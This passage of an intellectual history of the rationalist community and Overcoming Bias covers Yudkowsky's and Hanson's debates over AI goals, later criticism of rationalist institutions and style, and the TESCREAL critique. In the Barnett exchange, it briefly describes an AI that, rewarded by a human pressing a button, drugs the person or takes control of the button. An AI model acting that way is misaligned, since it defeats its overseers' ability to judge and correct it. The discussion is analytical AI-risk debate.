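The second part of Yudkowsky's case concerned the goals of a powerful AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagined someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that makes a chosen outcome more likely by resetting time until it happens. The person makes the obvious request, that she be far from the building, and the building explodes and throws her body clear. The device met the request as stated, without malice, but the request did not include her survival. Adding that condition would not be enough, since she might survive with terrible injuries. To be safe, the request would have to include everything that matters to the person making it.

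*Value is Fragile*, which Yudkowsky posted in January 2009, extended the argument with the example of a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Most of the value would be lost with that one missing part, just as dialing nine of ten digits of a telephone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar. In *In Praise of Boredom*, posted the same month, he wrote that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's expected worth.

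Hanson said he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values instead of some others. Yudkowsky answered that it looks lucky only to humans, who judge by their own values. A reader argued that any intelligent system has to explore to reach its goals, so something like boredom would appear without anyone designing it. Yudkowsky thought this outcome moderately likely in an evolved alien species, but unlikely in an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible.

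One commenter raised a further objection that connected this dispute to the one about takeoff. The commenter agreed that relentlessly pursuing a badly chosen goal would probably lead to a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if a single AI gained an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, because no one set of goals would decide the whole future if many AIs were competing.

Hanson gave his own answer in *Prefer Law To Values* in October 2009. He had asked his students what sort of robots they would like, and most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop were happy for robots to be powerful, but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson compared the choice to that of people who have to move abroad, who look for a place where they can prosper and are safe from theft and violence, without first surveying the locals'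 values. He argued that once robots were much more capable than people, humans would be like retirees, living on their property while others did the work. They would need robots to respect property rights, and the best protection was for the robots to use the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

One commenter replied that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values too. Another said the law would have to prevent any one party from seizing power, and asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. The risk of one party seizing power is the weak point in Hanson's proposal. Retirees are safe partly because no single group of younger people can take their property, so his answer on values depends on his being right about takeoff.

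*Value is Complex and Fragile*, a 2012 introduction for general readers, retells Yudkowsky's story of the burning building to explain why an advanced AI would not behave like a very efficient butler.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued that language models had weakened part of this case. GPT-4 could judge everyday outcomes roughly as well as most people, and would answer sensibly if asked whether an explosion was a good way to get a mother out of a building. He thought a usable description of human values, which MIRI's writers had treated as very hard to produce, now seemed to be available. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand those values.

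Yudkowsky replied that the 2007 essay was about how much information has to get into an AI's goals, and that having the information somewhere else does not put it in the goals. Connecting a judge of outcomes to a powerful AI creates its own problems. If the judge is a person pressing a button, for example, the AI can drug the person or take control of the button. Barnett's argument makes the Outcome Pump a poor picture of current language models, which understand ordinary requests. But GPT-4's answers are little evidence of whether a much more capable system would act on that understanding.

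### Training people or changing institutions

Yudkowsky treated rationality as a martial art that people could learn through practice. Hanson responded to this metaphor in "Rational Me or We?", a popular early post on LessWrong. He argued that most people stay safe by living in peaceful places and paying others to fight, and that very few need to know a martial art. He thought society could likewise get more accurate beliefs from better institutions than from training everyone to reason well.

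Hanson's preferred institution was the prediction market. No country has adopted futarchy, his plan for governing with such markets, but he told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it was his best idea because it addresses the biggest question, how to combine information with values in a decision.

Both men relied on psychology that now looks less reliable. The Sequences drew on research into priming, the idea that a passing cue can change a person's behaviour without them noticing. In a well-known experiment, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo". Soon after Yudkowsky finished the essays, psychologists began repeating famous studies like this one and failed to find many of the effects. Some of the original researchers had searched their data for any publishable pattern, and a few of the results were fraudulent.

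Hanson used similar research during the takeoff debate. In "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", which *Our Thinking* reprints with his later posts on the subject, he reported laboratory findings that people think about distant things more abstractly and confidently. He concluded that people tend to imagine the future as a single global conflict and neglect the possibility of trillions of odd creatures mostly getting along. He admitted that a bias toward seeing something does not mean it isn't there. Some of the experiments used priming, including one that primed people with high social status, but Hanson still used the theory in 2022 to explain why people treat some things as sacred.

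Older and simpler findings have lasted better, such as that people judge their friends too generously and reject ideas because they sound strange. But knowing about a bias may not help much. In 2009, weeks after LessWrong opened, Scott Alexander argued there that advanced rationality training had brought its students few visible successes beyond what ordinary good sense would have. By 2014, CFAR workshop alumni often said that the main benefit was the friends they made among fellow alumni.

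Some habits did spread among rationalists and effective altruists, who routinely put a number on their uncertainty, such as a 10% chance of nuclear war this century, and give high status to people with good forecasting records. They also use prediction markets, though mostly for information and seldom to make decisions, the use Hanson had hoped for. Many of their organisations use blinded work tests in hiring, in which applicants spend perhaps three hours on a realistic task and someone grades the result without knowing who wrote it. Blinding prevents the grader from favouring a friend, which an interviewer may still do even after reading the Sequences.

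## Critics on insularity and style, and the replies

Some critics think rationalists favour their friends more broadly, by mostly reading, hiring and believing one another. Others dislike how rationalists write, or the politics they attract. Most of these critics have LessWrong or later organisations in mind, but a few complaints began on Overcoming Bias.

### Moderation

The editors of Overcoming Bias could remove comments, and some readers resented it. When Yudkowsky announced the plan for LessWrong in January 2009, he told a critic called Caledonian that he looked forward to downvoting the critic's comments instead of deleting them. Caledonian asked whether someone was holding a gun to Yudkowsky's head, and wrote that Yudkowsky already had a partly closed system and would soon have "a completely closed memetic sphere" around himself.

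Another critic had persistently attacked Yudkowsky's plans and moral views. None of this commenter's comments on Yudkowsky's posts had been deleted, but three on Hanson's had. The commenter still supported deleting comments, because they thought busy and thoughtful people would stop reading if the comments got worse. Someone else pointed to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where registered users can choose to see what the moderators have removed. Overcoming Bias had no such option, so its readers could not check whether the editors were removing abuse or disagreement.

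The best-known dispute over moderation happened later, on LessWrong. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future AI might torture simulated copies of people who had known about the idea and failed to help build the AI. Yudkowsky thought the post could distress readers, so he deleted it and banned the subject for five years, but the ban made the idea famous.

### An echo chamber

A reader of the 2009 survey worried that LessWrong could become an echo chamber, where agreement among members hid their growing distance from the outside world. The respondents were young, and many worked with computers or in engineering. Many had come from Overcoming Bias, so the worry applied to the blog's audience as well as to LessWrong.

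*Survey Results* partly supports this reader. More than 80% of those who gave a religious position were atheists, and 73% of those who described their moral theory were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. But respondents disagreed about some of the blog's favourite subjects. On average, they gave the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics a 56% chance of being correct, with a standard deviation of 33 points. Only three had signed up for cryonics, while 51 had decided against it.

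The blog also published a good deal of disagreement. Its two main authors, Hanson and Yudkowsky, argued about AI for weeks, and its contributors included economists and a statistician with careers elsewhere. However, most of the outside academics posted only occasionally. The arguments were real, but they were mainly between Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had known of each other's ideas before the blog began and already agreed that machine intelligence would transform the world.

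Critics who compare the rationalists to a church are mostly describing later institutions. In *Rationalists*, Kleske (2026) points to the workshops, the shared houses and the Secular Solstice, an annual ceremony with songs and speeches about the survival of humanity, and argues that people who leave can lose their whole social world. In 2007, a reader could leave Overcoming Bias just by no longer reading it. The first Solstice was in 2011, and the community's conference centre in Berkeley opened more than ten years after that.

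### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained to LessWrong's readers why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the institute. A reader reposted the part about the organisation itself as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*. In that part, Karnofsky wrote that the institute's staff and supporters seemed to think they were unusually rational, but that he had seen no good evidence for this.

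Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, which people had referred him to, and he enjoyed them and found little to disagree with. But he thought that good essays about rationality did not prove that their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball would not prove that their author could play. He considered successful companies, major prizes or clear innovations better evidence, and he did not see enough of these.

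Karnofsky thought this belief was already doing damage. When outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, its staff often seemed to blame the outsiders' reasoning instead of improving the arguments. They also gave too much weight to shared assumptions when choosing whom to hire and whose criticism to take seriously. He was also bothered by the theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the institute's budget was $541,080.

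The institute conceded much of this. A note at the top of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong quotes Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, who had read a draft. He agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered in clear writing. In the comments, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he took over, and most said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

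One reader found these admissions more worrying than the original complaints, because the institute had ignored the experts and basic textbooks on running a nonprofit. The reader wondered whether the institute also disagreed with mainstream AI researchers partly because it had neglected the basics of their field. Another reader, who had worked with several charities, thought the institute's history was fairly normal, since many groups take years to turn from a band of enthusiasts into a professional organisation, and everyone feels stupid afterwards for having taken so long.

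Muehlhauser did not accept success as the test of rationality, arguing in a longer reply that rationality, as psychologists measure it, predicts success only weakly. He admitted, though, that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality. Karnofsky answered that rationality should predict success well among people with similar advantages in life.

A commenter suggested a way to reconcile them. Psychologists study errors that are easy to demonstrate, such as letting the spin of a wheel affect a guess about how many African countries are in the United Nations, but few people's biggest problems come from such errors. If the commenter was right, someone could learn a lot about bias from Overcoming Bias and still run a charity badly.

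Many LessWrong users welcomed the critique. Some already agreed with most of it, and at least one changed their mind about donating to the institute. Karnofsky had told his readers that he expected a fair hearing and meant this as high praise. The users' response is evidence against the idea that the community was closed to criticism, though it doesn't address his complaint about hiring.

Four years later, Karnofsky had come to take the risk itself more seriously. He had once assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not being worried, but in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016) he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that effective altruists had noticed an important problem early. He still thought that much of the community gave too little weight to testing its ideas against results.

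### AI safety and the universities

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a related criticism of today's AI safety field. Much of the field's research now happens at AI companies and nonprofits, and the nonprofits depend heavily on a few funders linked to effective altruism. One is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers often live with, date and work alongside one another, and some publish first on LessWrong.

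An article in Transformer argues that a few ideas can dominate a field like this without enough scrutiny. Academics who work on language processing complain that newcomers studying the inner workings of AI models keep reinventing methods because they don't engage with mainstream journals and conferences. Another group of researchers compared studies of AI scheming to the ape-language research of 50 years ago, in which confirmation bias and a closed circle of colleagues led scientists astray.

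David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual places, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective companion site to LessWrong, requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. Overcoming Bias similarly required new authors to get Hanson's approval.

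Researchers defend the arrangement mainly for its speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science also works badly, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT write their reviews. Universities cannot afford to train the largest models. Academics also did some of the excluding. Krueger says that most of them considered the field "very fringe" until quite recently.

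This is a good reason to put results online before journal review, but a weaker reason never to ask outsiders to review them.

A former Vox journalist has offered a broader defence. He went to an effective altruism conference in 2015, was dismayed by how much people talked about AI, and wrote a critical article about it. Eleven years later he wrote that he had been badly wrong. He had assumed that computer scientists, banks and insurers would have been preparing for the danger if it were real, and he now thinks they were worse at prediction than he had believed. He works for Coefficient Giving, so he is no longer an outsider.

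His experience is a reason not to dismiss a claim because only a small group believes it. But he credits that group with seeing that AI would matter enormously, and says its members disagreed about the dangers. Their being right about AI's importance does not settle whether Yudkowsky's more specific claims about takeoff are correct.

### Length, vocabulary and confidence

Readers of Overcoming Bias disagreed about Yudkowsky's style while he was still writing there. One told him in January 2009 that his "assorted ramblings" on quantum mechanics and AI theory had opened "a huge number of doors for me". Another welcomed his plan to organise the essays better because it was an excellent excuse to put off reading them. A third suggested, half-jokingly, keeping a discussion site good by writing long, detailed posts on obscure subjects so that casual visitors would get bored and leave. Long posts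 may also drive away busy experts who could have corrected them.

*Rat Traps*, Han's 2024 essay in the magazine Asterisk, traces the genre from the comments on Overcoming Bias to the present. Han discovered it in 2015 and found it "frequently insightful, sometimes obvious, often annoying and rather pompous". Han writes that Yudkowsky's habit of reasoning aloud one step at a time is deeply satisfying at its best, and that it got ordinary internet users to read about abstract subjects. Han also liked being able to choose beliefs one by one instead of accepting a whole political package.

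By 2024 Han had lost patience with Yudkowsky's writing. One recent post was an imaginary dialogue of about 7,700 words, and the top comment quoted a single paragraph that summarised most of it. In another, Yudkowsky argued his own side and gave the weak objections to unnamed friends. Han could forgive these habits in the Sequences, which Yudkowsky wrote in his twenties, but was disappointed that Yudkowsky had kept them and that so many others had copied them.

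The private vocabulary includes "updating", for changing one's mind in response to evidence, and "inferential distance", for the number of steps between what a listener already believes and what a speaker wants to explain. Han has no objection to most of the ideas but dislikes it when people repeat the words until they mean very little. People tend to resist arguments from anyone who doesn't speak their dialect, so the jargon makes outsiders harder to persuade. Gelman felt similarly about the language gap when he wrote for Overcoming Bias.

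Han also complains that rationalist blogs mostly cite one another and the Sequences. On Overcoming Bias, the links let Yudkowsky build on an argument without repeating it, and a doubtful reader could go back and check it. But anyone who wanted to challenge one essay might have to read dozens of others first.

Kleske compares the Sequences to scripture that new members are expected to read and that others cite by chapter and verse. Kleske also says they were first published on LessWrong, not Overcoming Bias. Members did not have to read them all in 2009, since many survey respondents had not done so.

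Overconfidence is a more serious charge than bad style. The reader who feared an echo chamber in 2009 also thought members might trust their rationality too much outside their own fields. Engineers and programmers work with designed systems, where a few clues can reveal the whole plan, and they may go badly wrong when they reason the same way about things nobody designed.

Another reader replied that cranks are more often scientists whose first idea was right but ignored, and who then avoid their colleagues and talk to an admiring public. The first reader gave the example of Linus Pauling, the Nobel-winning chemist who promoted vitamin C as a cure for cancer. The reader then admitted knowing only a couple of cases and some anecdotes, and having made the mistake the comment had warned about.

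Han admires how much Yudkowsky taught himself after leaving high school early, but thinks that teaching himself also led him to reinvent existing ideas and talk down to his readers. Krueger has warned LessWrong that some established researchers see unsupported claims there, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", and conclude that its users know very little but feel very certain.

Critics have been overconfident too. A LessWrong commenter who called two of the Singularity Institute's papers unprofessional saw no evidence that computers would soon go from less intelligent than insects to more intelligent than orangutans, and that judgement has proved less accurate than the institute's.

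### Hanson's posts on sex and inequality

Hanson's posts on Overcoming Bias caused controversy long after it had stopped being a group blog. In April 2018 a man who identified with "incels", men who resent their lack of sexual partners, drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto. Days later Hanson asked on the blog why people who care about unequal incomes seldom care about unequal access to sex. He wrote that people with little access might hope to gain by organising and at least implicitly threatening violence. Slate ran an article asking whether he was America's creepiest economist.

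Some readers accused Hanson of wanting to force women to have sex. He answered that "redistribute" only means changing a distribution, that he had mentioned paying people compensation, and that others had suggested promoting monogamy. His reply addresses the accusation about force, but not the objection that he treated women's choices as a resource to share out, and did so just after a massacre. Yudkowsky and the other early authors had no part in the post.

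### Politics and ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres see the rationalists as part of a larger ideology. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to bring about a safe Singularity, modern cosmists hope that humanity will spread through space and merge with its technology, and longtermists prioritize the far future.

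In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, share founders and supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. They trace the movements' values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people therefore remain common among those building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems that have defined tasks and can be made safe.

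The theory groups people who fear AI with people who want to build it faster. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres writes that both hope for a future of abundance, immortality and trillions of people among the stars, and see AGI as the most direct route to it, but that some of them came to fear AGI would kill everyone first.

*Against TESCREALISM* objects to each reason for the grouping, arguing that a movement is not wrong just because someone connected with it once had bad ideas, that people can belong to two movements without the movements being the same, and that there is nothing sinister about wanting a much better world. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

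The early history of Overcoming Bias supports part of the theory, since several of the blog's authors were transhumanists. But that label did not fit its economists, and its two main authors disagreed about what a good future with AI would need. Effective altruism also had its own origins. Overlapping membership explains how ideas travelled between these groups, but it doesn't show that the groups inherited their values from eugenics.

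Other critics connect the rationalists to neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy and often favours rule by a monarch or a chief executive. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, accuses the community of incubating race science and "an affection for autocracy". Critics usually make this claim about LessWrong after it separated from Overcoming Bias, when discussions of eugenics and evolutionary psychology attracted some neoreactionaries. One LessWrong participant founded the far-right blog More Right.

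In LessWrong's 2016 survey, only 28 of 3,060 respondents (0.9%) chose the label "neoreactionary". Yudkowsky has also firmly rejected the movement. Neoreactionaries could still have had some influence, because a few people can write a large share of the comments, and others may hold similar views without using the label.

The survey is even weaker evidence about who read Overcoming Bias between 2006 and 2009. It took place seven years after LessWrong opened, and most of its respondents had probably never read the old blog. The 2009 survey is closer to that period. Six of the 138 people who gave a readable political answer called themselves conservatives, but neoreaction was not yet a familiar label.
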